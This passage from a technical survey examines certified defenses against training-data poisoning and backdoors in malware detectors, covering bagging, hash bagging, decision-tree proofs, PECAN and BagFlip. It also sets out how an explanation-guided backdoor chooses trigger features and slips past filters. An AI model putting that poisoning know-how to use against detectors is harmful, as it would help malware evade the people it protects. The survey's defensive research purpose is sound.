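| Most altered files that a unanimous vote can withstand | 750 | 2,075 |

Bagging has the larger advantage against alterations because the two proofs count them differently. With partitions, an altered file can damage two models. Bagging draws each file with the same probability whatever its contents, so altering a file affects only the models that would have drawn it anyway. Jia and colleagues therefore measure an attack as the size of the larger of the clean and poisoned training sets, minus the number of files they share. This measure counts an alteration, or a deletion paired with an insertion, as one change, while the symmetric difference counts either as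 two.

The bagging theorem also allows the training algorithm to be random, so a company doesn't have to fix every seed. But the pipeline still has to meet the other conditions, such as computing feature-scaling constants separately for each model.

Jia and colleagues prove that no larger radius is possible without assumptions about how the base classifiers learn. As with partitions, *s* controls the trade-off, since larger subsamples produce better models but are more likely to contain poison. Their experiments used only images. With 1,000 models and subsamples of 100 handwritten digits, certified accuracy was 91.1% when the attacker could poison 100 of the 60,000 training images.

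### Estimating the vote from a finite number of models

A company that trains 1,000 models and gets 700 votes for "malicious" knows only that the true share is probably near 70%. To certify the prediction, it needs a lower bound on that share. Jia and colleagues compute one with the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution of the votes. They put this lower bound for *p*₁ into the theorem, along with an upper bound for *p*₂. If the lower bound isn't higher than the upper bound, the system abstains.

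Their usual setting allows a 0.1% chance of error. For a single file, this raises the share of the 1,000 models needed to certify the prediction against 600 altered training files from 68.1% to 73.0%. But the same 1,000 models classify every file, and a 0.1% chance of error on each of EMBER's 200,000 test files could produce up to 200 wrong certificates on average.

Jia and colleagues therefore apply the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error by the number of files. The chance that even one certificate in the whole set is wrong is then at most 0.1%. The price is a wider interval for every file. Using their method, one can work out the share of votes needed to certify 600 altered files at *s* = 200:

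| Files covered by the 0.1% error limit | With 1,000 models | With 10,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0% | 69.7% |
| 200,000 | 76.6% | 70.9% |
| 10 billion | 78.8% | 71.6% |

The required vote share grows slowly with the number of files, because dividing the permitted error by even a huge number only slightly shifts the tail cutoff of a binomial distribution. Even for 10 billion files, bagging needs a smaller share of the vote than the 90% that disjoint partitions need against alterations.

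The comparison is much closer for insertions. With 1,000 models and 200,000 files, bagging needs 700 votes (70.0%) to certify a prediction against 600 inserted files, the same share that partitions need. The statistical allowance cancels bagging's advantage. This comparison is more relevant for an anti-malware company, since an upload to a public platform is an insertion. Training 10,000 models would lower the requirement to about 64%, but training and scanning would take ten times as much computation.

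The correction also increases abstentions. With 1,000 models and the error limit divided across 200,000 files, a file needs at least 593 votes for one label to get a verdict, even at a certified radius of zero. Partition aggregation does not abstain on close votes for this reason, because its vote is an exact count.

The guarantee also covers only a fixed number of files, which the company must choose without knowing how many the detector will see. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) lists this as a drawback of probabilistic defenses, which must retrain thousands of models after reaching the limit. Deterministic defenses can use the same models forever. The difference may not matter much in practice, since companies retrain their detectors regularly anyway and could choose a generous limit for each version.

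A more serious difficulty is that the interval is valid only if the file was chosen without regard to the subsamples the company drew. A malware author who can scan thousands of variants might find one for which a larger share of these models votes "benign" than in the ideal ensemble. The company would then overestimate the radius of that verdict. Keeping the vote counts secret and occasionally drawing new subsamples would each make the search harder.

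### What bagging achieved on EMBER

Jia and colleagues did not test bagging on malware, but Zhang and colleagues did, as a baseline for a defense that adds noise to bagging. They trained 1,000 neural networks on subsamples of EMBER's 600,000 labelled files and applied the correction for the full test set. The attacker could alter training files in any way. The last two columns show certified accuracy for two subsample sizes.

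| Altered files | Poisoning rate | *s* = 300 | *s* = 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 82.65% | 79.06% |
| 300 | 0.05% | 76.30% | 76.23% |
| 600 | 0.10% | 72.94% | 73.50% |
| 900 | 0.15% | 61.78% | 68.45% |
| 1,200 | 0.20% | 0% | 14.74% |

At 600 altered files, nearly three quarters of the test files had a correct verdict that no such attack could change. That share collapses between 900 and 1,200 altered files because, under the theorem, certifying 1,200 alterations at *s* = 300 takes about 987 of the 1,000 votes, and apparently no correctly classified file got that many.

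The starting accuracy is the weaker part of the result. It is far below the original EMBER model's, and guessing would score 50%. Small subsamples probably caused some of the loss, and Zhang and colleagues may have lost more by reducing each of the 2,351 features to two possible values, which their noise method requires. They report accuracy without false-positive rates, so the table doesn't show how many errors were false alarms.

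The comparison also covered Contagio, a much smaller malware dataset with 6,000 training files and 135 features, using random forests trained on subsamples of 30 files. Certifying a vote took little computation once the models were trained. The radius depends only on the vote count, so the software can compute a table of radii in advance and look up each result. For the handwritten digits, building the table for bagging took 16 seconds, while training 1,000 networks took about 16 hours on one graphics processor.

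### Guarantees for a whole set of files

Certified accuracy is calculated as if the attacker could choose a different poison for every file, although all the verdicts come from one training set. A *collective certificate* instead limits how many verdicts a single poisoning attack could change. Suppose three models classify three files. Models 1 and 2 call file A malicious, models 2 and 3 call file B malicious, and models 1 and 3 call file C malicious, while the remaining model votes benign each time. An attacker who can control any one model could overturn the verdict on any given file, so certified accuracy is zero. But each model belongs to the majority on only two files, so at least one verdict must survive, and which one depends on the model the attacker controls.

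Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, turn this into an optimisation problem. In the version for their own defense, each model gets a variable that is 1 if the attacker has changed its training data and 0 if not. A solver looks for the values that change the most verdicts within the attacker's budget. If the solver finishes, the maximum is exact under the usual assumption that the attacker fully controls any model whose training data has changed.

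The problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case quickly, so the solver may not finish. Chen and colleagues therefore also split the test set into small groups, solve each one separately and add up the results. The sum is an upper bound on the damage, and with one file per group it equals the ordinary file-by-file count. On CIFAR-10 with 50 models and a budget of 5, the file-by-file method left 2,732 of 10,000 predictions open to change. The solver reduced that to 2,572 on the whole test set under a time limit, and to 2,146 on groups.

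### Hash bagging

Collective certificates work best when each training sample can reach only a few models. Ordinary bagging does not guarantee this once the company has drawn its subsamples. Chen and colleagues show this on Bank, a two-class dataset with 35,211 training samples. They trained 20 models on 5% of the data each, so a sample reached one model on average. They could not certify any predictions against an attacker with a budget of two samples. Random sampling would put roughly ten of the training samples into six or more subsamples, and two of those ten can be enough to reach more than half the models.

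This seems to contradict Jia and colleagues because the two papers certify different things. Jia and colleagues average over every subsample the company might draw, so no training sample is more influential than another. Chen and colleagues take the drawn subsamples as fixed and let the attacker pick the most influential samples.

The remedy, *hash bagging*, replaces the random draw with hash functions. With one hash function, it is the same as deep partition aggregation. To provide more models, a second hash function divides the same data in a different way. An inserted or deleted sample reaches at most one model per hash function, and an altered sample reaches at most two. The certificate is deterministic, so it needs no confidence interval, but training must again be reproducible.

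On Bank, 20 models trained this way gave the following results for 10,000 test predictions. The budget counts an alteration as two units.

| Budget | Predictions that could change, counted file by file | Predictions that one attack could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 401 | 282 |
| 2 | 991 | 791 |
| 5 | 5,314 | 5,070 |

The collective count helps most at small budgets. With a larger budget, the attacker is more likely to find one combination of models that breaks nearly all the vulnerable predictions at once. Additional hash functions did not improve certified robustness. In an experiment that varied the number of models, robustness was highest when the models used each training sample exactly once, as in plain partitioning. The main benefit of hash bagging over partitioning is that it lets the defender choose the number of models and the size of their training sets separately.

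A collective certificate could still suit a malware detector better than a file-by-file one for some purposes. Chen and colleagues point out that counting only correctly classified test samples gives a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Similarly, a company could count only its benign test files to get an upper limit on the false alarms that one poisoning campaign could add, and do the same for missed malware. These totals are closer to what the company is accountable for than the certified radius of any one file.

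The total is little help against an attacker who cares about only one file. The advantage probably also shrinks when many of the files are variants of the same program, because the models would vote on them similarly, and an attack that changes one verdict would tend to change the others.

No collective certificate for a malware detector appears to have been published. Chen and colleagues used two small tabular datasets and two image datasets, with at most 100 models and 10,000 test samples. They allowed the solver two seconds per sample, so EMBER's 200,000 test files could take more than four and a half days. An ensemble of 3,000 models would also make each problem much larger.

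## Decision trees, random forests and boosted trees

Partition voting and bagging work with any base classifier, and for malware the usual choice is some form of decision tree. The model released with EMBER, for example, uses boosted trees. Severi and colleagues note that many commercial products check a program's static features before letting it run, often as their first line of defense. These features are tabular data, and *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2022) describes random forests as among the most widely adopted models for such data.

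A *decision tree* classifies a file through a series of tests on single features, such as whether the file is larger than a certain size. The training algorithm finds the test that best separates the malicious training files from the benign ones, splits the files by that test, and repeats the search within each branch. A new file passes through the tests to a final branch, or *leaf*, and gets the majority label of the training files there. If two tests separate the training files almost equally well, one extra training file can change which test is chosen, and with it every later test in that part of the tree. Partly for this reason, most detectors combine many trees.

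### Why a random forest gets almost no certificate

A *random forest* is a form of bagging in which the base classifiers are decision trees and each split considers only a random selection of features. The standard algorithm does not come with a bagging certificate because its samples are too large. It uses *bootstrap* samples, each drawn by taking *n* files with replacement from a training set of *n* files.

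A given file escapes one draw with probability 1 − 1/*n*. It escapes all *n* draws with probability

(1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ ≈ 1/*e* ≈ 36.8%,

so it ends up in about 63.2% of the trees. Suppose a forest has 100 trees and all of them call a file malicious. One poisoned training file reaches about 63 of them. If it could turn every tree it reaches, as the voting proofs assume, the count would become 37 to 63. Even a unanimous forest therefore has a certified radius of zero, and adding trees doesn't help, because the poisoned file reaches the same share of them.

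The bagging theorem shows how much smaller the samples would have to be. A unanimous vote survives *r* altered files only if more than half of the possible samples contain none of them, so (1 − *r*/*n*)ˢ must exceed ½. For EMBER's 600,000 labelled training files, this gives the following limits.

| Altered files | Poisoning rate | Largest sample per tree that allows a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00017% | about 416,000 |
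| 60 | 0.01% | 6,931 |
| 600 | 0.1% | 692 |
| 6,000 | 1% | 68 |

The limits for inserted files are almost the same. They assume an ideal ensemble in which every tree agrees, so a real forest would need even smaller samples.

In practice, one poisoned file among 600,000 training files will seldom change a random forest's prediction, but proofs based on the trees' votes can't show this because they don't account for how a tree learns.

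### Boosted trees depend on one another

Boosting is harder still to certify, because its trees are not separate models. Write *F*ₘ(*x*) for the score of file *x* after *m* trees. Each step adds a new tree *h*ₘ, scaled by a small constant *η*:

*F*ₘ(*x*) = *F*ₘ₋₁(*x*) + *η* · *h*ₘ(*x*).

In the simplest version, the algorithm fits *h*ₘ to the remaining errors, the differences between each training file's label and its current score. Those errors depend on all the earlier trees, and therefore on all the files used to grow them.

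Adding one training file can change every number that the first tree has to fit. For example, a training set might contain six malicious files, labelled 1, and three benign files, labelled 0. The algorithm starts by predicting the average label, 0.667, for every file, which leaves an error of +0.333 on each malicious file and −0.667 on each benign one. One additional benign file lowers the average to 0.6, and the errors become +0.4 and −0.6.

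Growing each tree on its own partition would not solve the problem. A poisoned file in the first tree's partition would change that tree's scores, which would change the errors the second tree is trained to fit, and so on through the later trees. Boosting also adds the trees' contributions into one score instead of counting votes, and one tree can contribute much more than another.

The remedy is to treat the whole boosted model as one base classifier. A company would split its files into *k* partitions, train a complete sequence of trees on each, and let the *k* models vote. Poison in one partition can spread from tree to tree, but it can change only that model's vote. The partition-voting proof then applies unchanged, as long as training is deterministic.

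The settings would have to change, though. With 3,000 partitions of 200 files each, a 31-leaf tree like those in the original EMBER model would have six or seven training files per leaf. If each model kept 100 trees, the ensemble would have 300,000, and every scanned file would have to pass through all of them.

### Random forests on hashed partitions

The same defense also works for random forests. Anisetti and colleagues built ensembles of 3 to 21 random forests, used a hash function to divide the training data among them, and took a majority vote. As far as they knew, nobody had applied this kind of defense to random forests before.

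One of their four datasets consists of Android apps, described by how often each sequence of three consecutive system calls occurs. They balanced the two classes, kept 11,607 apps for training and 2,901 for testing, and reduced the 25,802 features to the 1,000 most informative. Then they poisoned between 10% and 35% of the training data at random, in four ways: flipping labels, setting feature values to zero, replacing them with values typical of the other class, and replacing them with values outside the valid range.

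Only label flipping did much damage. These are the accuracies they measured on the Android test set:

| Flipped labels | One forest | 3 forests | 9 forests | 21 forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.1% | 97.1% |
| 10% (about 1,160) | 96.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.2% |
| 20% (about 2,320) | 92.2% | 96.7% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 30% (about 3,480) | 82.8% | 91.4% | 96.2% | 96.5% |
| 35% (about 4,060) | 76.3% | 84.0% | 93.7% | 96.2% |

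With 21 forests, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point even when more than a third of the labels were wrong, although the ensemble started 1.7 points lower than a single forest. The pattern was similar but weaker on the smallest dataset, which had 864 training samples. The ensembles did not help against the three attacks on features, which lowered a single forest's accuracy by only 0.4 points on average across the four datasets.

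None of these results is a proof, and the voting proof can't explain them because every forest trains on some wrong labels. With 21 forests and 35% of the labels flipped, each forest trains on about 553 apps, about 193 of them mislabeled. The improvement probably comes from averaging. Trees that fit their training data closely reproduce its wrong labels, and in an ordinary forest each flipped label reaches 63% of the trees. When each flipped label reaches only one of 21 forests, the forests make different mistakes, and the vote cancels many of them. An attacker who chose which labels to flip to change the verdict on one app could do better than this test with random flips suggests.

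Anisetti and colleagues compute no certificates. With 21 forests, a certificate could cover at most 10 flipped labels, or 0.09% of the Android training set, and their procedure would not support even that for inserted files. After hashing, they assign the apps in each hash group to the forests in turn, so that all forests get equally large training sets. One inserted app can shift the position of every later app in its group and change several forests. Flipped labels don't cause this problem, because the hash uses only the features. But they can change which 1,000 features are selected as most informative, which would void a certificate.

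The ensemble required modest computing resources. On a machine with 16 processor cores, training one forest on the Android data took 3.2 seconds. Training three took 2.3 seconds because they trained in parallel. Total processor time rose from about 25 to 45 seconds, and memory use rose from about 1 to 3.75 gigabytes.

*Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) tested boosted trees without a partition defense. XGBoost, a popular boosting library, held up slightly better than a random forest. LightGBM did about as well as XGBoost, but an older form of gradient boosting did far better than either. XGBoost and the older method had similar accuracy on clean data, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference.

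### Proving that a single tree's verdict is constant

To prove that poisoned files cannot change a decision tree's classification, one has to analyse the training algorithm itself. In *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) do this for a single tree with a tool called Antidote.

The analysis starts from a training set *T* to which an attacker may have contributed up to *n* unidentified files. The clean training set must therefore be *T* with at most *n* files removed. If every such set produces a tree with the same verdict on the file under test, the poison did not change that verdict. This guarantee is narrower than the certificates for partition voting. It covers insertions but not deletions or alterations, because a deleted file, or the original version of an altered one, is missing from *T*.

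Their example has 13 training samples with one numerical feature and a tree with a single split. With "benign" and "malicious" in place of their two colours, nine files have a value of 10 or less, seven of them benign and two malicious. The other four files have higher values and are all malicious. To choose a split, the algorithm multiplies the size of each branch by its *Gini impurity*, a measure of how mixed its labels are, and adds up the results. With two labels in shares *p* and 1 − *p*, the impurity is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Splitting at 10 gives

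9 × 2 × (7/9) × (2/9) + 4 × 0 ≈ 3.1,

which is the lowest score available. A test file with the value 5 goes to the left branch, where seven of the nine files are benign, so the tree calls it benign.

Checking directly whether the tree would make the same prediction if up to two of the 13 training files were poison would mean training 92 trees, because there are 78 ways to remove two files, 13 ways to remove one, and one way to remove none. For a training set of 1,000 files and up to 10 removals, the number of trees is about 10²³.

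Antidote instead runs the training algorithm once on a description of the whole family of training sets:

1. It represents the family by the list of files and the number *n* of possible removals.
2. For each possible split, it calculates a range that contains the split's score for every set in the family. It keeps every split that might have the lowest score.
3. For each of these splits, it follows only the branch that the test file would take, which is again a list of files and a number of removals.
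4. At the leaf, it calculates a range for each label's share. If the lowest share for one label is above the highest share for every other label, the verdict is proved.

In the example, the best split always separates the low values from the high ones, whichever two files are removed. In the left branch, removing two benign files lowers the benign share to 5/7, and removing the two malicious ones raises it to 1. The benign share always stays above half, so all 92 trees would classify the test file as benign.

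The method can fail to prove something true because its ranges are wider than necessary. Suppose four files might be missing. A simple calculation treats the number of benign files (3 to 7) and the size of the branch (5 to 9) as independent. That gives a benign share between 3/9 and 1 and a malicious share between 0 and 2/5. The ranges overlap, so the proof fails, even though removing any four files from this branch leaves at least three benign files and at most two malicious ones. Antidote uses a more precise formula for this step but loses precision elsewhere.

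Antidote loses the most precision when several splits remain possible. It can merge the resulting branches into one description, which is fast but imprecise. In one example, merging two five-file branches, each with one possible removal, produces a nine-file branch with five possible removals. Antidote can also follow every branch separately, which is more precise but can take far more time and memory.

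### How much the single-tree proofs cover

Drews and colleagues tested decision trees of depth 1 to 4 on small datasets. Three datasets had 120, 456 and 664 training samples, and the largest had 13,007 training images of handwritten 1s and 7s. On the largest, they tried to certify 100 test images. With greyscale images and trees of depth 2, they certified 38 of the 100 against 64 inserted images, or 0.5% of the training set. These proofs took about 800 seconds each on average. They certified one image against 192 insertions, or 1.5%.

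Partition voting can cover 64 insertions with about 130 models, each trained on about 100 images. That many images would probably be enough for a model to tell a 1 from a 7, so voting seems to need less computation for a guarantee of this size. Antidote has the advantage of certifying an ordinary tree, which doesn't have to be replaced with an ensemble.

Tree depth is the main obstacle. With black-and-white images and 64 possible removals, following every branch separately took an average of 0.5 seconds for trees of depth 2, 32 seconds for depth 3 and 933 seconds for depth 4. With greyscale images, which allow many more splits, every attempt at depth 3 exceeded the one-hour limit, even at 0.05% poisoning, or about 7 images. A tree of depth 4 has at most 16 leaves, while EMBER's original model has 100 trees with 31 leaves each and was trained on 46 times as many samples as the image trees.

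Antidote could be more useful inside a partition ensemble, where each tree is trained on few files. Suppose 2,100 of 3,000 trees classify a file as benign and ties count as benign. Under the usual voting proof, an attacker has to change 601 votes and therefore needs at least 601 inserted files. If Antidote could prove that each benign vote withstands two inserted files, changing one would take at least three, and the attack would need at least 1,803. Mohgaonkar and colleagues apply the same principle to neural networks and flipped labels, but no published system appears to apply it to trees.

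Certification would be slow. On the medical dataset, with 456 training samples and 30 features, a proof at depth 3 took 26 seconds on average. At that speed, examining 3,000 trees would take almost 22 hours for every scanned file, and EMBER has far more features. Shallow trees would be faster to certify but probably worse at detecting malware.

### Added files and changed labels

*Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) extends Antidote to two other kinds of change. The paper studies biased data, such as hiring records with unfair rejections, but the mathematics also applies to poisoning.

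In Meyer and colleagues' *missing data* model, up to *m* samples are missing from the available training set. The proof must therefore hold for every way of adding up to *m* samples with any features and labels, even when there are infinitely many ways. For a malware company with a clean archive, this shows whether the next *m* uploads could change a verdict, which is a different question from the one Drews and colleagues ask. In the *label-flipping* model, the files stay the same but up to *l* labels may be wrong. Meyer and colleagues can also combine the models, or restrict the changes to one group of samples.

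Most of the procedure stays the same, but the ranges at each branch need new formulas. If *c* of the *N* files in a branch are benign, adding *m* files puts the benign share between *c*/(*N* + *m*) and (*c* + *m*)/(*N* + *m*). Flipping *l* labels puts it between (*c* − *l*)/*N* and (*c* + *l*)/*N*, within the limits of 0 and 1. In the left branch of the earlier example, with seven benign and two malicious files, this gives:

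| Change to the branch | Lowest benign share after two changes | Most changes that leave a benign majority |
|---|---|---|
| Files removed | 5/7 (71%) | 4 |
| Files added | 7/11 (64%) | 4 |
| Labels flipped | 5/9 (56%) | 2 |

The last column assumes that the split does not move, which the full proof has to establish. A flip has twice the effect because it removes a file from one side and adds it to the other. This is consistent with the usual rule that a flipped label counts as two units of radius.

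The largest main experiment used Adult Income, a dataset of 32,561 training records for predicting a person's income bracket. The trees had a depth of 2 and were right 83% of the time. The table shows the share of test predictions proved constant.

| Changed share of the training set | Records | Proved constant, records added | Proved constant, labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | about 16 | 96.0% | 95.8% |
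| 0.1% | about 33 | 86.9% | 72.9% |
| 0.2% | about 65 | 72.8% | 70.2% |
| 0.4% | about 130 | 60.9% | 34.8% |

At 0.7% and above, both tests ran out of memory on a machine with 96 gigabytes. The percentages also include predictions that are constant but wrong, so they aren't comparable with certified accuracy.

With 0.2% of the labels flipped, Meyer and colleagues certified 94.5% of predictions on a survey of drug use but only 47.8% on a set of criminal records. They attribute the difference to how cleanly the first split separates the classes. By that reasoning, EMBER might give better results than a real stream of files, which includes disputed ones.

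Meyer and colleagues altered the data at random, retrained the tree, and found that some of the uncertified predictions changed. For many others they found neither a proof nor a counterexample, so a low certification rate partly reflects the limits of the certification method.

Both tools handle only single trees. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) adds randomness to training to limit the influence of any one sample. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) lists certificates designed for linear models, nearest-neighbour classifiers, graph neural networks and support vector machines, and describes voting as the most popular strategy. A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no poisoning certificate designed specifically for random forests or boosted trees.

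### Trees that resist changes to the tested file

Papers on "robust" trees are easy to find, but most of them address a different attack. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), for example, concerns an attacker who modifies the input to a finished model. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) continues that line of work. In the notation used for poisoning certificates, where *f*(*D*, *x*) is the verdict on file *x* after training on *D*, the two guarantees are:

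- against changes to the tested file, *f*(*D*, *x′*) = *f*(*D*, *x*) for every *x′* close enough to *x*
- against poisoning, *f*(*D′*, *x*) = *f*(*D*, *x*) for every *D′* close enough to *D*.

Robustness to changes in the test file does not imply robustness to poisoning, or vice versa. In the 13-file example, the tree splits at 10 and the test file has the value 5, so an attacker can raise that value by up to 5 without changing the verdict. This margin does not account for files planted in the training set, which could move the split to 4 and send the unchanged test file down the other branch.

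The word can also refer to measured results. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) added modified copies of training samples, equal to 25% of the original set, and retrained random forests and XGBoost models for detecting phishing and network intrusions. The extra samples made XGBoost about as resistant as an ordinary random forest to one kind of modified phishing input. The experiment measured attacks on the inputs being classified and gives no bound on the effect of poisoning.

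Statisticians use "robust" in another sense, for methods that limit the influence of outliers. *Robust XGBoosting for Regression* (2026) modifies XGBoost to do this when predicting numerical values, and reports that LightGBM was considerably more vulnerable to outliers even with similar modifications. Because the outliers are in the training data, this is closer to a defense against poisoning, though like a filter it can miss poisoned samples that look ordinary.

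## Backdoors whose trigger is also in the tested file

The certificates from partition voting, bagging and the tree proofs cover changes to the training set but assume that the tested file stays the same. In a backdoor attack the file changes too, because the attacker adds the trigger to the malware before releasing it. A certificate that covers only changes to the training data can therefore be valid even when the detector misses that malware.

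### What a voting certificate proves about a triggered file

Let *x* be a piece of malware and *x′* the same malware with the trigger in it. The company only ever sees *x′*. If partition voting gives *x′* a radius of *r*, it has proved that

*f*(*D′*, *x′*) = *f*(*D*, *x′*) for every training set *D′* with |*D* ⊖ *D′*| ≤ *r*.

So *x′* gets the verdict that an ensemble trained on clean data would have given it. The original file *x* does not appear in the statement. Suppose 2,900 of 3,000 clean models call the original malicious, but only 800 do so after the trigger is added. The benign verdict then has 2,200 votes and a radius of 700. An attacker who inserts up to 700 files cannot change this verdict, which is wrong but is already the one the attacker wants.

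*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* can therefore count backdoors as covered only on the condition that the trigger would fail without poisoned data, or *f*(*D*, *x′*) = *f*(*D*, *x*). Together with the certificate, this condition gives

*f*(*D′*, *x′*) = *f*(*D*, *x*),

so the poisoned ensemble still catches any malware that the clean one would have caught. Zhang and colleagues make this last equation their definition of robustness to backdoors. They require a proof that it holds for every *x′* the attacker could make from *x* with a permitted set of changes.

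The condition is natural for images, where the trigger is often a small patch that doesn't affect a clean model's prediction. It is much less natural for malware, because the attacker picks features that already influence the verdict. Severi and colleagues found that a clean neural network often misclassified almost all benign programs as malicious once they carried certain triggers. This error wouldn't help an attacker, but it shows that the triggers can strongly affect a clean model. A stealthier version of their attack uses values typical of benign software, which could push malware towards a benign verdict even without poisoning.

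The first reading is defensible because a voting certificate removes whatever the attacker gained by poisoning. The attacker can still use ordinary evasion, editing a file until a cleanly trained detector misses it, but companies face that problem anyway. However, the malware gets through whether the cause is poisoning or evasion, so a company that wants a guarantee about triggered malware needs the stronger definition.

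### The explanation-guided backdoor

The standard test case is the attack by Severi and colleagues. The attacker uses SHAP, an explanation method that estimates how much each feature of a file pushes the model's score up or down, to choose a few influential features and a value for each. Together, these features and values form the trigger. The poisoned files keep their correct labels, so the attacker doesn't need to control the labelling.

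The results depend on the model, the trigger and how freely the attacker can edit the file. The table's last column counts only malware that the clean model had caught.

| Files and model | Features in the trigger | Poisoned training files | Triggered malware still caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, LightGBM | 8 of 2,351 | 1% (6,000) | under 3% |
| Windows, neural network | 32 of 2,351 | 1% (6,000) | 5.05% |
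| Windows, neural network | 128 of 2,351 | 1% (6,000) | 0.75% |
| Windows, LightGBM, editable features only | 17 of 2,351 | 1% (6,000) | 56% to 83% |
| PDF, random forest | 30 of 135 | 1.5% (at most 150) | 21.09% |
| Android, linear model | 30 of about 545,000 | 2% (at most 2,580) | 42.9% |

Poisoning 0.25% of the training set (1,500 files) with the strongest version of the attack made LightGBM worse than random guessing on triggered malware. The neural network was more resistant, and trigger size affected it more than the number of poisoned files did. False positives rose by less than 0.1 percentage points for LightGBM and by 0.1 to 0.2 points for the network, so a company monitoring its ordinary error rates might not notice the attack.

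The attacker doesn't need access to the company's model. A 16-feature trigger designed on the neural network cut LightGBM's accuracy on triggered malware by about 82% at 1% poisoning. The attack also worked about as well when the attacker had only a fifth of the training data.

The row for editable features is the most realistic for Windows. Severi and colleagues wrote a tool that puts the trigger into real programs, but it could reliably control only 17 features. When they ran the modified programs in a sandbox, every benign one kept its benign label, and 61% to 66% of the malicious ones still behaved maliciously. With twice as many poisoned files, the restricted attack on LightGBM was about as strong as the unrestricted one.

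Filters caught some versions of the attack and missed others. An isolation forest, which flags samples that are easy to separate from the rest, found all 6,000 poisoned files when the trigger used unusual values, but it also flagged about 11,000 benign files. When the trigger copied a combination of values common in benign software, it found only 204 poisoned files. Filters caught the attack only when the defender first reduced the data to its 32 most important features.

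Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with only 600 poisoned files, 0.1% of EMBER's training set. The isolation forest discarded 73,961 files and caught 146 of the poisoned ones. A clustering method discarded 122,323 and caught 204, and a filter designed for malware data discarded 647 and caught none.

### PECAN: counting only the models that resist the trigger

Zhang and colleagues built their defense, PECAN, by adding one step to partition voting:

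1. As in partition voting, a separate neural network trains on each of *k* partitions.
2. For each network, a verification program tries to prove that the verdict stays the same for every version of the tested file that differs in at most *q* features.
3. If the program can't prove this, the network abstains.
4. The system predicts the label with the most votes, including the votes of abstaining networks, and then calculates how much poisoning the prediction can withstand.

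The verification program, CROWN-IBP, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. It starts with the values the features could take after the attacker's changes and computes the range of possible outputs at each layer. If the final range lies entirely on one side of the cutoff, no permitted change can alter the verdict. As with the tree proofs, the ranges are wider than necessary, so the program can fail to verify a network that is stable.

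Let *N*₁ be the number of stable votes for the winning label, *N*₂ the number of stable votes for the runner-up, and *N*₃ the number of abstaining networks. With the same tie term *τ* as in partition voting, the certified radius is

*r* = ⌊(*N*₁ − *N*₂ − *N*₃ − *τ*) / 2⌋.

The proof assumes the trigger controls every abstaining network. Poisoning *r* partitions can remove at most *r* of the winner's stable votes, leaving *N*₁ − *r*. The runner-up can get its own *N*₂ votes, another *r* from the poisoned partitions, and all *N*₃ votes from the abstaining networks. Under the formula, the winner stays ahead even in this case.

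A radius of zero means the trigger alone can't change the prediction, though one poisoned file might. If the number inside the brackets is negative, there is no certificate. If no network abstains, the formula is the same as for plain partition voting.

Suppose 2,800 of 3,000 networks call a file malicious and 200 call it benign. Plain voting gives a radius of 1,299. If the stability check fails for 400 of the malicious votes and 100 of the benign ones, the radius becomes ⌊(2,400 − 100 − 500 − 1) / 2⌋ = 899, which is 400 lower. Each unstable network in the majority lowers the radius by one, the same as a poisoned file. Unstable networks in the minority don't lower it, because the proof already counts their votes against the winner.

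With two classes, only the stable votes for the winning class matter. A verdict of malicious withstands 600 altered training files only if at least 2,701 of the 3,000 networks call the file malicious and provably keep doing so whichever *q* features the attacker changes.

Zhang and colleagues' proof for possibly poisoned training sets also covers changes to the tested file. If PECAN certifies a verdict on a file containing the trigger, an ensemble trained on clean data would give the same verdict on the original file, as long as the attacker stayed within the budgets for changing the training set and the file.

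The proof applies to any model whose stability can be checked deterministically, so the methods for protecting trained boosted trees against modified inputs could be used here. Zhang and colleagues tested only neural networks, and kept them small because CROWN-IBP fails more often on deeper designs. They also trained the networks to pass the check, which makes more votes stable. A more precise program took 42 minutes to check one small photograph against a hundred larger networks.

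### BagFlip: hiding the trigger in random noise

BagFlip, an earlier method from Zhang and colleagues, protects the tested file with randomness instead of a stability check. It trains each model on a random subsample, as in bagging, and randomly replaces some of the feature values. It adds the same kind of noise to the tested file before the models vote. Because the noise sometimes erases the trigger and sometimes creates it by accident, the original and triggered files can look alike once the noise is added.

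The certificate depends on how much the distributions of noisy copies of the original and triggered files overlap. For example, if the trigger changes one feature with two possible values and the noise flips each feature with a probability of 5%, noisy copies of the original file have the original value 95% of the time, while noisy copies of the triggered file have it 5% of the time.

In the worst case, the models call the file malicious mainly when they see the original value. If a share *p* of the votes on the original file is malicious, and *p* is at least 95%, the triggered file is guaranteed a malicious share of only

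5% + 19 × (*p* − 95%),

where 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. For this to exceed one half, *p* must be above 97.4%, and that is before allowing for a single poisoned training file. With three trigger features, the required share is above 99.99%, which a sample of 1,000 models cannot establish even if they all agree.

More noise lowers the share of the vote needed for a certificate. At 20% noise, certifying a prediction against a one-feature trigger requires only 87.5% of the vote. Models for handwritten digits remain accurate with that much noise, but Zhang and colleagues report that models for EMBER remain accurate only at the lower level. BagFlip's certified radius against backdoors is almost zero on EMBER, but it did produce usable certificates for one-feature triggers on Contagio, a much smaller PDF dataset.

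BagFlip is stronger when the attacker leaves the tested file alone and changes only one feature in each poisoned training file. With 1,200 training files altered (0.2%), Zhang and colleagues certified 57.36% of EMBER test files, while the best bagging result was 14.74%. The guarantee covers altered training files but not inserted or deleted ones, which is a serious gap when attackers can upload new files. Like bagging's guarantee, it holds only with high probability.

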